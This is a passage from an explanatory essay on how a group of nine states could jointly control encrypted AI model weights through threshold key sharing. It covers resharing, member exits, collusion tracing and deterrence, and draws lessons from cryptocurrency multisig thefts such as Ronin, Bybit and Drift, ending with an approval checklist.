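An old keyholder could sabotage the handover by starting its line at the wrong number. If keyholder 1 started at 2 instead of 1, the new shares would still lie on a single line and look consistent, but the secret would become 8. *Pivot* (2026), which describes resharing for a key held by a group of servers, therefore requires each old server to prove that its starting number comes from its certified share. The new group then signs a certificate for the values used to check its shares. Such a record would also help the founders in a dispute over which set of shares was current.

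Resharing keeps the same key, so the new group can open every file already encrypted under it.

Any six of the nine founders can reshare the key without the other three. They could exclude those three, add other states or lower the quorum to two. Six founders can already decrypt the weights, but resharing lets them permanently give that ability to others. A treaty can forbid this, but the cryptography does not prevent it.

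### Old shares still open old files

A refresh does not disable the old shares. In the example, 15, 29 and 18 still give 7. Old six-of-nine shares become useless only when no more than five survive anywhere. At least four founders must therefore destroy every copy of their old shares, including backups, before a thief copies any of those shares.

Nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of an ordinary share, because its holder could have made a perfect copy first. An HSM can sign a statement that it has erased a share, but the statement does not cover earlier copies, and the founders would have to trust the HSM's maker. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (2024) describes a scheme that avoids this problem by using quantum states as shares. The holder deletes a share by measuring it in a way that destroys the information and produces a certificate that others can check. The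 founders would need to preserve the quantum states for years, which looks far beyond present technology.

Former members could therefore regain access. Suppose three founders leave over 20 years, each keeping its original share and a copy of the encrypted weights. If three founders who are still members also kept their original shares, the six could decrypt the original model, even though the three remaining founders could do nothing on their own under the current rules.

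Encrypting the same weights again under a new data key would not help, because the former members would still have the old file. It would also require decrypting the weights on some machine, which is risky. New versions of the model are easier to protect. If the founders encrypt each new version with a new data key and give no share of that key to a state that has left, the state's old shares cannot help decrypt that version. The versions a former member can still open will become increasingly outdated, though an old model may still be dangerous.

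### Checking and replacing shares

Founders can replace a lost share by resharing the key to the same nine members as long as six working shares remain, so they need to know about losses early. In the example, keyholder 3 can prove that it still has its new share, 17, without revealing it. The published values let everyone calculate 234, which equals 13^17 (modulo 311).

1. Keyholder 3 picks a random number, say 10, and publishes 13^10 = 126.
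2. The others send it a random challenge, say 4.
3. It answers with 10 + 4·17 = 78, which is 16 modulo 31.
4. The others check that 13^16 equals 126 · 234^4. Both are 18.

The random number hides the share. Someone who had lost the share could pass only by guessing the challenge, which is practically impossible with numbers of realistic size. The device must never use the same random number twice. If it used 10 again with a challenge of 5, it would answer 2, and anyone could subtract the earlier answer, 16, to get the share (2 − 16 = 17 modulo 31).

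The ML-KEM design allows a simpler test. Another founder encrypts a random number with the keyholder's public key, and the keyholder decrypts it and sends it back. This shows that the keyholder can still decrypt its share, provided it has also checked the hash of its copy of the file.

Neither test shows that the founder will cooperate in a real decryption, or that nobody else has a copy of its share. The tests also help only if the founders have time to act. If the cryptographers had tested their keys halfway through the voting, they could have restarted the vote sooner, but under a 3-of-3 rule the votes already cast would still have been unreadable.

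The other remedies for loss all affect secrecy. The table assumes that over ten years each copy or piece of a share has a 10% chance of being lost and a 10% chance of being stolen, independently. These figures are again illustrative and leave out founders that refuse to take part.

| Remedy | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that an attacker gets a quorum | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: one copy each, any six of nine | 0.8% | 0.006% | Nobody notices losses until a decryption |
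| Each founder keeps a backup copy | 0.0001% | 0.2% | Thieves have two places to try |
| A neutral body holds a tenth share, any six of ten | 0.2% | 0.015% | Five founders and the body can decrypt |
| Lower the quorum to five | 0.09% | 0.09% | Five founders can decrypt |
| Each founder splits its share among three of its own institutions, any two of which can rebuild it | 0.007% | 0.000004% | One government may control all three |
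| Test every year and replace lost shares | 0.0015% | 0.006% or less | Six founders must cooperate each time |

A plain backup makes loss very unlikely but theft about 36 times as likely. Splitting the share within each country reduces both risks. A founder could give one piece to its central bank, one to its defence ministry and one to its parliament, and thieves would have to break into two of them to get that founder's share. Splitting shares within each country and testing them every year looks like the best combination, because neither measure changes how many founders must agree.

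Giving a neutral body a tenth share, alongside nine founders with one each, weakens the founders' power to block decryption. With a quorum of six, four founders can no longer block it if the body sides with the other five. The founders could instruct the body to use its share only to replace lost ones, but they would have to trust it to obey.

### When a member leaves

The founders should agree on the exit procedure before they encrypt anything, because a state that is about to be expelled has little reason to help design one. A workable procedure might be:

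1. The leaving state gives 90 days' notice, or six of the other eight sign an expulsion order. The treaty says in advance what counts as grounds for expulsion.
2. The others remove any of their HSMs that are in the leaving state's territory and stop sending decrypted weights there.
3. They choose the new quorum. Two thirds of eight, rounded up, is six, but three states could then block decryption instead of four. A quorum of five keeps the blocking number at four but makes it easier to decrypt.
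4. At least six founders with working shares reshare the key to the eight that remain, for every version they want to keep.
5. The eight prove that their new shares work and sign a record of the new set. They then destroy the old shares, the backups and the HSM keys that protected them.
6. They remove the leaving state's signing key from every device that requires signed approvals.
7. They encrypt the next version of the model with a new data key and give the leaving state neither the file nor a share.
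8. The leaving state destroys its own share and device in front of the other delegations.

The procedure works even if the leaving state refuses to destroy its old share, because that share is useless without five more from the same set. The other states must therefore destroy their old shares, even if they trust each other completely. Issuing new shares doesn't stop the leaving state from using any readable copy of the weights it already has.

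A contested exit is most dangerous if the leaving state hosts other founders' devices. Even if it hosts only two, the maximum allowed, and seizes both, all six founders that still have shares must take part in the resharing, so any of them can demand concessions first. The founders could avoid this by removing their devices at the first sign of a dispute or by keeping backups elsewhere.

Resharing also fails if too many states leave together. If four founders withdraw with their shares, neither they nor the remaining five can reach the quorum of six, so the model stays locked until at least one state changes sides. A tenth share held by a neutral body would let the five recover the model, which may be the strongest reason to have one, but it would also let that body decide which side gets the model.

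After a coup or an invasion, two governments may claim the same share. The other founders can put off deciding which is legitimate by treating the share as missing, resharing the key to the remaining eight, and readmitting the state once they recognise a government. Whoever controls the old device would then have one outdated share. An exiled government would temporarily lose its say, and it might object strongly if the founders were about to vote on whether to use the model against the invader.

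Admitting a state uses the same resharing step. A tenth member raises a two-thirds quorum to seven, and four states can still block decryption. The new member could also help open every version covered by the resharing, including models from before it joined. The founders could limit the new member to later versions if they used separate shares for each version. That would be a sensible precaution, because a state that joins and soon leaves can keep whatever it was given.

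## Collusion among keyholders

Refreshing stolen shares and replacing lost ones protects the key from anyone with fewer than six of the nine shares, but not from six founders who agree to decrypt the weights in secret. Each founder already has the encrypted file, so the six only need to combine their shares on a computer in one of their capitals. The other three would notice nothing, because their own shares and files would not change.

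Any six shares give access to the weights, whether or not the founders voted, used the agreed machine or told the other three. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, note that without access to the keyholders' communications, the dealer cannot tell that they have pooled their shares, let alone prove it to a judge.

Even if some shares leaked, they might not show who was responsible. A quorum can reconstruct the whole curve and calculate everyone else's share. In the original 3-of-5 example modulo 31, keyholders 1, 2 and 3 have the shares 15, 29 and 18. They can work out the other two:

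- keyholder 4: 15 − 3·29 + 3·18 = −18 = 13 (modulo 31)
- keyholder 5: 3·15 − 8·29 + 6·18 = −79 = 14 (modulo 31)

They could then leak 13 and 14 to cast suspicion on keyholders 4 and 5. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, give this as one reason leaked shares are poor evidence.

### Collusion, coercion and theft

The threat of punishment might deter founders from colluding willingly, but a founder under pressure has less choice. If the United States threatened to withdraw its troops unless an ally handed over its share, the ally would weigh the penalty for giving in against the loss of American protection.

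The ally might try to resist by handing over a false share, but the US could check it against the values that the founders publish under Feldman's scheme to show that they dealt the shares honestly. Splitting the share among several of the ally's own institutions helps more, because the US would have to pressure more than one of them.

If one state steals five shares and combines them with its own, a penalty could not have deterred the victims, because they did not choose to give up their shares. The penalty might even fall on them, since a stolen share looks the same as one its owner sold.

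### Tracing a leaked share

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who offers keyholders $100 for each share. The buyer specifies a calculation that sellers use to disguise their shares before handing them over, and a program that recovers the secret from enough disguised shares. The paper's method aims to prove to a judge that a particular keyholder sold its share.

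Each keyholder has a secret number that the dealer never sees. The dealer has a second number, the mask, which it splits among all the keyholders. Together the two numbers determine one bit of the keyholder's Shamir share. Suppose that Japan's secret is 1011 and the mask is 1101. Multiplying them digit by digit gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. The total is even, so the bit is 0. (An odd total would make it 1.)

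An investigator who obtains the program and the disguised shares can use them to recover Japan's secret:

1. The investigator leaves Japan's disguised share alone and replaces the others with new ones that change the mask to 1000.
2. Japan's bit now equals the first digit of its secret. The investigator runs the program and infers the bit from the output.
3. The masks 0100, 0010 and 0001 reveal the other digits. A real program makes mistakes, so the full method uses many random masks and a standard algorithm that tolerates errors.
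4. The judge applies a one-way function to the recovered secret and compares the result with a value recorded when the dealer made the shares. The dealer never knew the secret, so it could not have invented the evidence.

The extra storage is small. In *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, Hoffmann notes that the shares grow with the square of the secret's size. In the basic construction, a share of a 256-bit key would take about 16 kilobytes instead of 32 bytes.

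A greater problem is that the investigator needs the dealer's records. These include all the Shamir shares, so anyone who kept them could decrypt the weights alone. The founders' key ceremony deliberately erases this information.

The investigator also needs the program and the disguised shares, which might come from an undercover agent posing as a buyer or from a buyer the police had caught. A founder collecting shares for itself has little reason to reveal them. Goyal and colleagues also leave out sellers who run a joint computation with the buyer, and they say the method becomes meaningless if a full quorum pools its shares. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026), which covers shares made of quantum states, also considers only groups smaller than the quorum, because larger groups can leak the secret without leaving anything useful to trace.

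### Tracing a decryption program

Boneh and colleagues address collusion by a full quorum. They assume that the colluders have built a decoder, a program that decrypts any file encrypted under the shared public key, and that a whistleblower hands it to an investigator. The investigator only needs to feed the decoder test files and see which ones it can open, and does not have to understand its code.

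In a simplified version, the investigator makes a test file that looks normal but does not work with Germany's key share. If the decoder still opens it, the investigator makes another that also excludes South Korea, then a third that also excludes Japan. The founder whose exclusion first makes the decoder fail must have helped to build the decoder. If it still works with all three excluded, the other six founders all took part, because the decoder needs six working shares.

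The published scheme keeps encrypted files small but gives each keyholder a large key share. It must also handle decoders built by fewer keyholders than the quorum, which need further contributions before they work. Some work only with exactly the right number of contributions. When there are many keyholders, an investigator cannot identify who built such a decoder and can only confirm a suspicion about a particular group. With nine keyholders, there are only 381 possible groups of five or fewer, so the investigator could test them all.

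Later work deals with several weaknesses that matter to the founders:

- **Who can investigate.** In the early schemes, only an authority with a secret tracing key could investigate. Canard, Papon and Phan (2025), in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, aim to remove this restriction. Otherwise, the founder with the tracing key could protect its friends.
- **Buyers inside the group.** Bormet, Faust and Othman (2026), in *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited*, show that existing techniques are vulnerable when the colluders give the decoder to another keyholder. A search that identifies one culprit might identify only the recipient. Their remedy is to identify several.
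- **The cost of catching everyone.** Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026), in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, prove that with all existing techniques, catching nearly a full quorum requires encrypted files that grow at least in proportion to the quorum. That is a burden for a network with hundreds of members, but probably not for nine founders with a 500-gigabyte model.

However, colluders who only want the weights do not need to keep a decoder, because they can recover one data key, decrypt the file and delete everything except the model. The readable weights are the same whichever six founders opened them, so finding a copy would not identify the culprits. Tracing is more useful against a group that wants to keep opening new versions, but that group could run an anonymous decryption service instead of handing over a decoder. Boneh and colleagues acknowledge that such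 a service could shut down as soon as it received a suspicious test file.

### Giving colluders evidence against each other

Secret sharing with snitching gives at least one colluder proof that it could use to betray the others. It relies on a calculation that is easy for one computer but impractical for several parties to carry out jointly without showing each other their data. In the version that requires every keyholder, it works as follows:

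1. Each keyholder picks a random number. The dealer picks a much shorter one.
2. Together they compute a hash of all these numbers without revealing them, and give the hash to a judge. The judge can be a program on a blockchain or simply a public notice board.
3. They repeat this many times, and the dealer encrypts the secret under a key derived from its short numbers.
4. To open the secret, one keyholder, called the chair, collects the others' numbers. For each hash, it tries every possible short number until it finds the one that matches.
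5. The chair now has numbers that it could not have found unless the keyholders had pooled theirs. If it sends them to the judge before the agreed opening date, they prove collusion.

The search must be long enough that colluders cannot do it as a joint computation. Suppose they could compute about a trillion hashes jointly. With 128 repetitions, the formula in Dziembowski and colleagues gives short numbers of 37 bits each. The chair would need about 9 trillion ordinary hashes, or roughly two and a half hours at a billion per second. For a smaller quorum, the scheme runs a two-person version for every pair of keyholders. Nine founders would have to compute 10,368 hashes jointly to set it up, and the later search would be longer.

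Only the party that does the search gets proof of the collusion. If the United States always acted as chair, it would be the only colluder with evidence, and it might also be the founder that most wanted the model. Washington would then have proof against any ally that gave in to its pressure, and the ally would have none against Washington.

The scheme also assumes that no single party, and no group whose members would never betray each other, controls a full quorum. Under a six-of-nine rule, it therefore offers no protection against a state that has stolen six shares. The Five Eyes hold five shares between them, so they would need an outsider. They could have the outsider send its numbers to them and keep all the proof within the alliance.

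A stronger version by Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) works even if the colluders use a trusted third party, such as a program on a blockchain. It also removes the joint hash calculations from the setup, but it too assumes that no large group of colluders trust one another.

In the original scheme, the evidence no longer shows collusion once the keyholders have lawfully opened the secret, because anyone who took part could then have it. Snitching is therefore better suited to a reserve copy that the founders hope never to use than to a model they open regularly.

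### Devices that act only on logged requests

A more practical approach is to keep each share in an HSM that releases it only for a request recorded in a shared log. The request would name the model version and the machine that will receive the data key. Each log entry would contain the hash of the previous one, so nobody could remove an entry without the other founders noticing.

The HSM also needs evidence that the other founders have seen the entry. If it accepted signed receipts from six founders, six colluders could sign for one another and hide the entry from everyone else. Requiring seven receipts would ensure that at least one came from outside the group. But any three founders could then block decryption by withholding their receipts, whereas four must refuse under the plain six-of-nine rule. Outside organisations could run the log instead, but the founders would have to trust them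 to keep it running and not hide entries.

This arrangement depends on the HSM preventing its owner from extracting the share. A colluding government has the device in its building and can spend years trying. Some founders might prefer to build their own devices for fear that a foreign product has been subverted, but a government that built its own could include a way around the log. Using a backup of the share kept outside the device would also bypass the log.

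Encrypting each share under keys from two makers' devices would also help, if one of the makers were a founder outside the owner's closest alliances. Six colluders would then have to defeat six foreign devices, although a foreign maker could still lock the owner out.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *When One Leak Pays Forever* that even if a share cannot leave its device, keyholders can hand over the whole device. They describe a scheme in which devices open only files from the current period, and the group replaces the devices as soon as a leak becomes public. For the founders, replacement would protect later versions of the model, but not a version that somebody had already decrypted.

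### Whether a penalty can deter a state

Lin and colleagues calculate how large a penalty must be to stop a quorum from selling its power to decrypt. They consider blockchain committees, whose members can lose a deposit. The penalty must at least equal the value of everything that a single leak makes decryptable, now and in the future.

In one example, the secrets of each period are worth $50,000, and each later period counts for 5% less than the one before. If a leaked key works forever, the expected penalty must be $1 million to deter the leak. If the group changes keys every four periods, about $185,000 is enough, and if it changes them every period, $50,000 is enough. A $500,000 fine with a 40% chance of being caught is an expected penalty of $200,000, which would deter a leak lasting four periods but is only a fifth of what a permanent key requires.

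The founders can likewise use a new data key and separate shares for each version, so that one secret decryption opens only one version. But the colluders can keep using that version for years. Suppose it is worth $10 billion to six colluders in the first year and loses a fixed percentage of its value each year. The table shows the expected penalty needed to deter each colluder if they shared the gain equally. The figures are illustrative.

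| Value lost each year | Total gain | Penalty per founder if discovery is certain | Penalty per founder if the chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | $3.3 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 20% | $50 billion | $8.3 billion | $20.8 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $16.7 billion | $41.7 billion |

These figures use Lin and colleagues' assumption that the colluders lose their place in the group after the leak. Colluders who escape notice would stay in the project and could secretly open the next version too.

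Deterrence is most likely to work when models lose value quickly and the colluders depend on the project for new ones. Suppose membership is worth $2 billion a year to a founder, which values each later year 5% less than the one before. Permanent expulsion would then cost it $40 billion. If the model loses half its value each year, the founder's share of the gain from collusion is $3.3 billion, so a 9% chance of expulsion would be enough to deter it. If the model loses only 10% a year, the chance would have to be about 42%.

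A penalty that lasts as long as a state uses the model would also fit the offence better than a single fine. For example, the other founders could withhold chips or technical support, but they would need to know that the state was still using the model.

They would also need the power to impose the penalty. Under an exit rule that requires six of the other eight founders, the three victims could not expel anyone. Two thirds of the possible groups of six include the US, which could probably train the next model without the project, so losing access to updates would be a much weaker threat to those groups than to the rest. The victims would have a stronger threat if they were the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because they could restrict supplies to the chip industry. Deposits held abroad might also help, unless the colluders were powerful enough to take them back.

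No penalty of this kind is likely to stop a government that expects the model to win a war or protect it from retaliation. Lin and colleagues show that if the value of a leak has no upper limit, no finite one-time penalty is large enough. Even if a model soon becomes outdated, a single use may be enough, for instance to design a weapon. The founders have more control over how much a government gains from one secret decryption. They can give each version its own key and avoid depositing the most dangerous models, although the allies would then have no protected access to those models.

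## How approvals fail in practice: cryptocurrency thefts and frozen funds

In the best-documented failures of m-of-n control, an outsider deceived the keyholders or broke into something they shared, rather than one keyholder betraying the others. Most of the evidence comes from cryptocurrency, where anyone with enough valid signatures can take the coins and a public ledger records every theft.

A system's nominal quorum is the number of signatures it requires. Its effective quorum is the smallest number of separate break-ins or deceptions that would give an attacker those signatures. In these cases the two differed, and the effective quorum was often one.

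### Nine validators and one company

Ronin is a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) for the video game Axie Infinity. Players moved coins between Ronin and the larger Ethereum blockchain through a bridge. Withdrawals needed approval from any five of the bridge's nine validators, the computers that supervised it. On 23 March 2022, an attacker used five valid signatures to take 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a digital coin worth a dollar), a total of about $620 million.

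Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to reach all four. *Kill Chain* (Howard, 2026) describes the bait as a fake job offer. The fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation associated with the game. The DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf in November 2021, when the company was struggling with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attacker used it to get the fifth signature.

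Suppose again that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each independent party. If all nine validators are independent, the chance of getting five signatures is 0.09%. If one company runs four of them, the attacker needs only that company and one of the other five, and the chance rises to 4.1%. The forgotten permission raises it to 10%.

Ronin had set the quorum at five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), it raised the quorum to eight after the theft. On the same assumptions, and with the permission withdrawn, this cuts the attacker's chance of success to about 0.005%. But any two validators could then stop withdrawals, so Sky Mavis, which had four, could do so alone.

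Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and did not notice the theft for six days, until a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company raised $150 million from investors and added its own funds to repay users. According to The Hacker News' *U.S. Seizes Cryptocurrency Worth $30 Million Stolen by North Korean Hackers* (2022), American authorities later seized over $30 million, which the analysis firm Chainalysis put at about 10% of the stolen funds after adjusting for prices.

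Three months after the Ronin theft, the blockchain company Harmony lost about $100 million from its Horizon bridge. The security firm Halborn says any two of five keys could approve a transfer, though some other reports say two of four. Harmony said in a statement quoted by Security Affairs that it stored the keys itself, had encrypted each one twice, and let no single machine read more than one. The attacker still got into the company's systems and decrypted several of the keys.

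The Defiant's *Harmony Hit by $100M Hack in Latest Exploit of Cross-Chain Bridges* reports that the founder of an investment firm had warned in April that compromising two signers would be enough for a theft of this size. After the theft, Harmony required four of five signatures. The higher threshold would add much less security than it seems to if one company still stored all five keys.

Howard points out that anyone can verify the theft, but only Harmony's own report supports its account of how the attacker got in, including the claim that someone tricked a developer into installing malicious software six days earlier.

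### Signing without seeing

At Radiant Capital and Bybit, the authorised signers used their own keys to approve transactions whose real content they did not see, so the attackers did not need to steal any keys.

Radiant, a cryptocurrency lending project, lost about $50 million on 16 October 2024 during what its developers thought was a routine adjustment. Three of them had malware on their computers, according to SecurityWeek's *$50 Million Radiant Capital Heist Blamed on North Korean Hackers*. They kept their signing keys in hardware wallets, small devices that sign without releasing the key. The malware displayed the genuine transaction on the computer screen and sent a different one to the wallet. The developers signed the substituted transaction without being able to read it on the device, which is called blind signing.

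According to Halborn, the attack raised no suspicion because transactions sometimes failed for harmless reasons. The attackers could therefore collect signatures on false transactions while the developers attributed the errors to an ordinary glitch. Radiant had also simulated the transactions and reviewed the results, but simulating the genuine transactions could not reveal that the wallets were signing different ones.

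Safe, which makes the approval software Radiant used, denied that anyone had compromised its interface and blamed blind signing, according to CryptoSlate. Both accounts can be true, because malware on a developer's computer can change what an uncompromised program displays.

Radiant required signatures from any three of eleven people. A long list of signers makes it easier to find three who are available, but it also gives an attacker more people to target. If each signer independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three are compromised is 9%. Radiant later changed the requirement to four of seven, which lowers the chance that enough signers are compromised to 0.27% under the same assumption.

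Bybit's loss four months later was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The exchange used Safe's software for a wallet that needed at least three signers. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved a transaction that cost Bybit over $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*).

This time the attackers altered the approval software at its source. Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft, reported in its interim findings that they had broken into a Safe developer's computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). They planted their code on 19 February, and it did nothing for almost 47 hours, until Bybit made a routine transfer. The code targeted only Bybit's wallets, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, and the signers' screens showed the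 destination they expected. Sygnia found no breach of Bybit's own infrastructure.

More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same web page. The nine founders could make the same mistake by hiring one company to write the software that displays decryption requests. An intruder at that company could show every delegation a request to open last year's model for a test, while sending their HSMs a request to open the newest model for the intruder's own machine.

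Suppose instead that each of the nine founders checks requests with its own software and has an independent 20% chance of missing a false one. The chance that at least six miss it is 0.3%. If all nine use software from the same supplier, an attacker may only need to compromise that supplier.

### Approvals that did not expire

On 1 April 2026, attackers took about $295 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, using approvals that members of its security council had signed earlier. Any two of the council's five members could hand over control of the platform. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the attackers misled two members about what they were signing and did not need to steal their keys.

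A signed transaction on Solana normally becomes invalid within a minute or two. A feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid until someone submits it, which is convenient for people who sign on an offline computer. Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* relays the platform's own timeline:

- On 23 March, durable nonce accounts appeared for two council members, along with two that the attackers controlled.
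- On 27 March, Drift moved to a new council because a member had changed.
- On 30 March, another durable nonce account appeared for a member of the new council, which gave the attackers two of the five approvals.
- On 1 April, the attackers submitted the approvals and took over the platform within minutes. They then removed its withdrawal limits and emptied it.

The change of council apparently made some of the earlier approvals useless, since the attackers had to obtain another approval. Drift could also have required a waiting period before any transfer of control. The auditing firm QuillAudits notes that the new council had no waiting period, so the other three members, who did not know about the transfer, had no chance to question it.

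Stone (2026) reports in *Drift Hacker Moves $61M in Ether Through Tornado Cash* that the victims had recovered about 1% of their losses by October. Solana developers have proposed abolishing durable nonces in 2027. Brooks (2026) says in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* that this would force exchanges and custodians to rethink how they sign transactions offline.

### A hundred shares and one flaw

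Ronin blamed its loss on having too few validators and set a long-term target of over 100. Chainflip, an exchange that swaps coins between blockchains, had 150 validators holding shares of a signing key. Every signature required 100 of them, and Chainflip replaced the key every three days. On 21 November 2026 an attacker nevertheless produced valid signatures and took about $12.6 million, nearly everything in the affected Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

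Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* summarises the Chainflip project's own report on the theft. A day before the theft, the attacker registered a validator account with the minimum deposit. The account never joined the active group or received a share of the key, but registering let it connect to the computers of validators that held shares. Chainflip says a flaw in a third-party networking library then let the attacker run programs on those computers and copy their shares. Coinzeitung's *Chainflip-Hack traf auch Bitcoin-Tresor* notes that some of these steps are still unconfirmed.

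If the account is right, one flaw exposed enough shares to meet a quorum of 100. Replacing the key every three days gave little protection, because the attacker seems to have needed only about a day. The founders' share refresh would not stop such an attacker either.

Every Chainflip withdrawal carries a serial number, and by the time of the theft the numbers had reached about 315,000, but the attacker's had 39 digits. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) cites an analysis by the data firm Bitquery, which found that this was the only one of 299,677 signatures since 2023 to break the sequence. A vault that refused numbers out of sequence would have blocked this transaction, though the attacker could probably have tried the next number instead. Chainflip's systems also produced a warning after the first bitcoin left, but it did not trigger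 an automatic response.

### The wallets that nobody could open

Parity Technologies had the opposite problem in 2017, when its customers could not move their money even though they still had their keys and agreed with each other.

Parity's multi-signature wallets for ether relied on one shared program, or library, on the Ethereum blockchain, which contained the instructions for moving the coins. Parity had replaced the library on 20 July after thieves exploited a flaw in the old one. The new version was also flawed, because nobody had claimed ownership of the library and any stranger could. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed this out in early August and recommended a fix, according to the law firm Proskauer. Parity regarded the fix as an enhancement and left it for a later update.

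On 6 November 2017, a user named devops199 made himself the library's owner and then triggered its self-destruct function. This froze 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, according to Parity figures quoted by the security company Sophos. An early estimate put the value at $146 million. The number of signatures each wallet required made no difference, because the wallets needed the library for any transfer and their owners could not connect them to a replacement.

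Recovering the frozen funds was technically possible, but it required a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that the computers running the network would have to adopt. In December, Parity published four variants of a proposal that would let people install new code at the address of a destroyed program. Hacking Distributed (2017) examined the security implications and urged caution. A general power to undo destruction could bring back programs that people believed were permanently gone, possibly with different code. A later proposal would have restored only Parity's library.

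Neither got enough support, so the ether stayed frozen. Ethereum had already used a hard fork in 2016 to reverse a theft, and the dispute over it had split the network in two. Many users did not want another exception, even for people who had clearly lost their money through someone else's mistake.

The founders face an equivalent danger if their key shares are useless without a shared device or program. With threshold decryption, they can avoid this by publishing the file format and method, so that any of them can write a new program to combine the partial decryptions. A device that holds the only complete key is more like Parity's library, but the founders would have no equivalent of a hard fork to recover from its loss.

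| Case | Signatures required | What had to fail | How it failed | Loss and known recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company | It ran four validators and still had permission to use a fifth | $620 million; about 10% seized |
| Harmony, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | One company | It stored all the keys | $100 million; an exchange blocked 124 bitcoin |
| Radiant, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | Three computers | Malware hid what the wallets were signing | $50 million |
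| Bybit, February 2025 | At least 3 | One software supplier | All the signers saw the same false display | Over $1.4 billion |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | Two people | They signed approvals that did not expire | $295 million; about 1% repaid by October |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100 of 150 | One piece of software | A flaw exposed the validators' shares | $12.6 million |
| Parity, November 2017 | Set by each wallet | One library | A stranger destroyed it | 513,774 ether frozen |

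The table cannot show how often quorums fail, because attacks that a quorum stops rarely make the news, whereas a company that loses its customers' money has to explain what happened. The companies that lost money also wrote much of the evidence, and they had an interest in describing their attackers as sophisticated.

### Coins can come back

Coin thefts are recorded on a public ledger that anyone can check. Sky Mavis did not notice its loss for six days, although the withdrawals were visible there the whole time. Secretly decrypting the founders' weights would leave no such record.

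Some of the coins were also recoverable. Thieves have to move them through exchanges to spend them, which gives the exchanges a chance to freeze them. Binance, for example, froze $5.8 million from the Ronin theft, according to The Record's *More than $30 million seized from North Korean hackers*. Sky Mavis could use other money to reimburse users for coins that weren't recovered. Neither remedy would undo the copying of a model. Being locked out of a model is less final than being locked out of Parity's ether, because the founders could pay to train another model.

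The founders might decrypt a new version a few times a year, so they can spend days checking each request. This gives them a clear advantage over a bridge or exchange, which has to approve withdrawals all day and annoys customers when it delays them.

They would probably also face stronger opponents. Investigators have linked five of the six thefts, all except Chainflip's, to North Korea. A richer state could devote far more people and money to obtaining the weights of a leading model.

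### A checklist for approving a decryption

1. For every share, list who runs the device, who wrote its software, who maintains the building's network and who can reset the passwords. No name should appear beside more than three shares, because four can block decryption.
2. Give every temporary permission an end date that the device enforces, and have another founder check the list of permissions before each decryption.
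3. Keep requests short enough to read in full. Each should name the model version, the hash of its encrypted file, the machine that will receive the data key, that machine's public key and the purpose.
4. Show the request on a separate device with its own screen and software from a different supplier. Officials should confirm the hash and the public key with at least two other capitals over a channel that the requesting machine does not control.
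5. Sign nothing that the device cannot display. If an approval fails, stop and find the cause before signing again.
6. Make approvals expire, for example after seven days, and cancel all of them whenever a member, a device or the quorum changes.
7. Wait three days between the sixth approval and the release of any partial decryption, and notify all nine founders when the wait begins.
8. Let any founder's alarm pause the process automatically, without waiting for an official to decide whether the alarm is serious.
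9. Keep enough documentation and spare equipment that no single device, program or supplier is indispensable.

The number of administrators can matter more than any change in the quorum. Suppose one American contractor maintains the devices of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An attacker then needs to break into only the contractor and two other founders, three break-ins instead of six. If each break-in has a 10% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance is 0.8%, over 100 times the chance with nine independent founders. The contractor could also block decryption alone. If a fifth founder let the same contractor look after its device during an office move and forgot to end the arrangement, the founders would repeat most of Ronin's mistake.

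A waiting period is useful only if someone can act during it. The simplest rule is that any founder that has approved may withdraw its approval until the wait ends. If exactly six have approved and one withdraws, the decryption stops unless another founder approves in its place. This lets deceived founders correct their mistake without letting the three that never approved block a decision they merely dislike. Each founder should also be able to raise an alarm that pauses a request, but only once and for perhaps another three days, because unlimited pauses would amount to a veto.

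Each founder's HSM would have to enforce the three-day wait. The wait would not stop an attacker who had copied six shares out of their devices, as the Chainflip attacker apparently did. It would also come under the same pressure as the storage delay for the Thor missiles. The founders would find it easier to keep the wait if they agreed that stopping a running model never requires one.

Officials also need practice, some of it unannounced. A few times a year, an inspector could send the delegations a false request, with one wrong character in the receiving machine's public key or a display that does not match the device. The HSMs should run in a test mode with dummy shares, so that a mistaken approval releases nothing. The founders could then replace the 20% assumed above with the measured rate at which delegations approve false requests. They should also record whether several delegations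 approve the same false request, since that would mean the delegations' checks are less independent than they look.

The recovery drill should simulate the worst case the founders consider plausible, in which the display software is compromised, one supplier's devices have stopped working, and nobody knows whether an earlier approval is still valid. The founders would have to cancel every pending approval, rebuild the combining program from the published method on a clean computer, and open a dummy file with six of the remaining shares.

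## Release on a date or after an event

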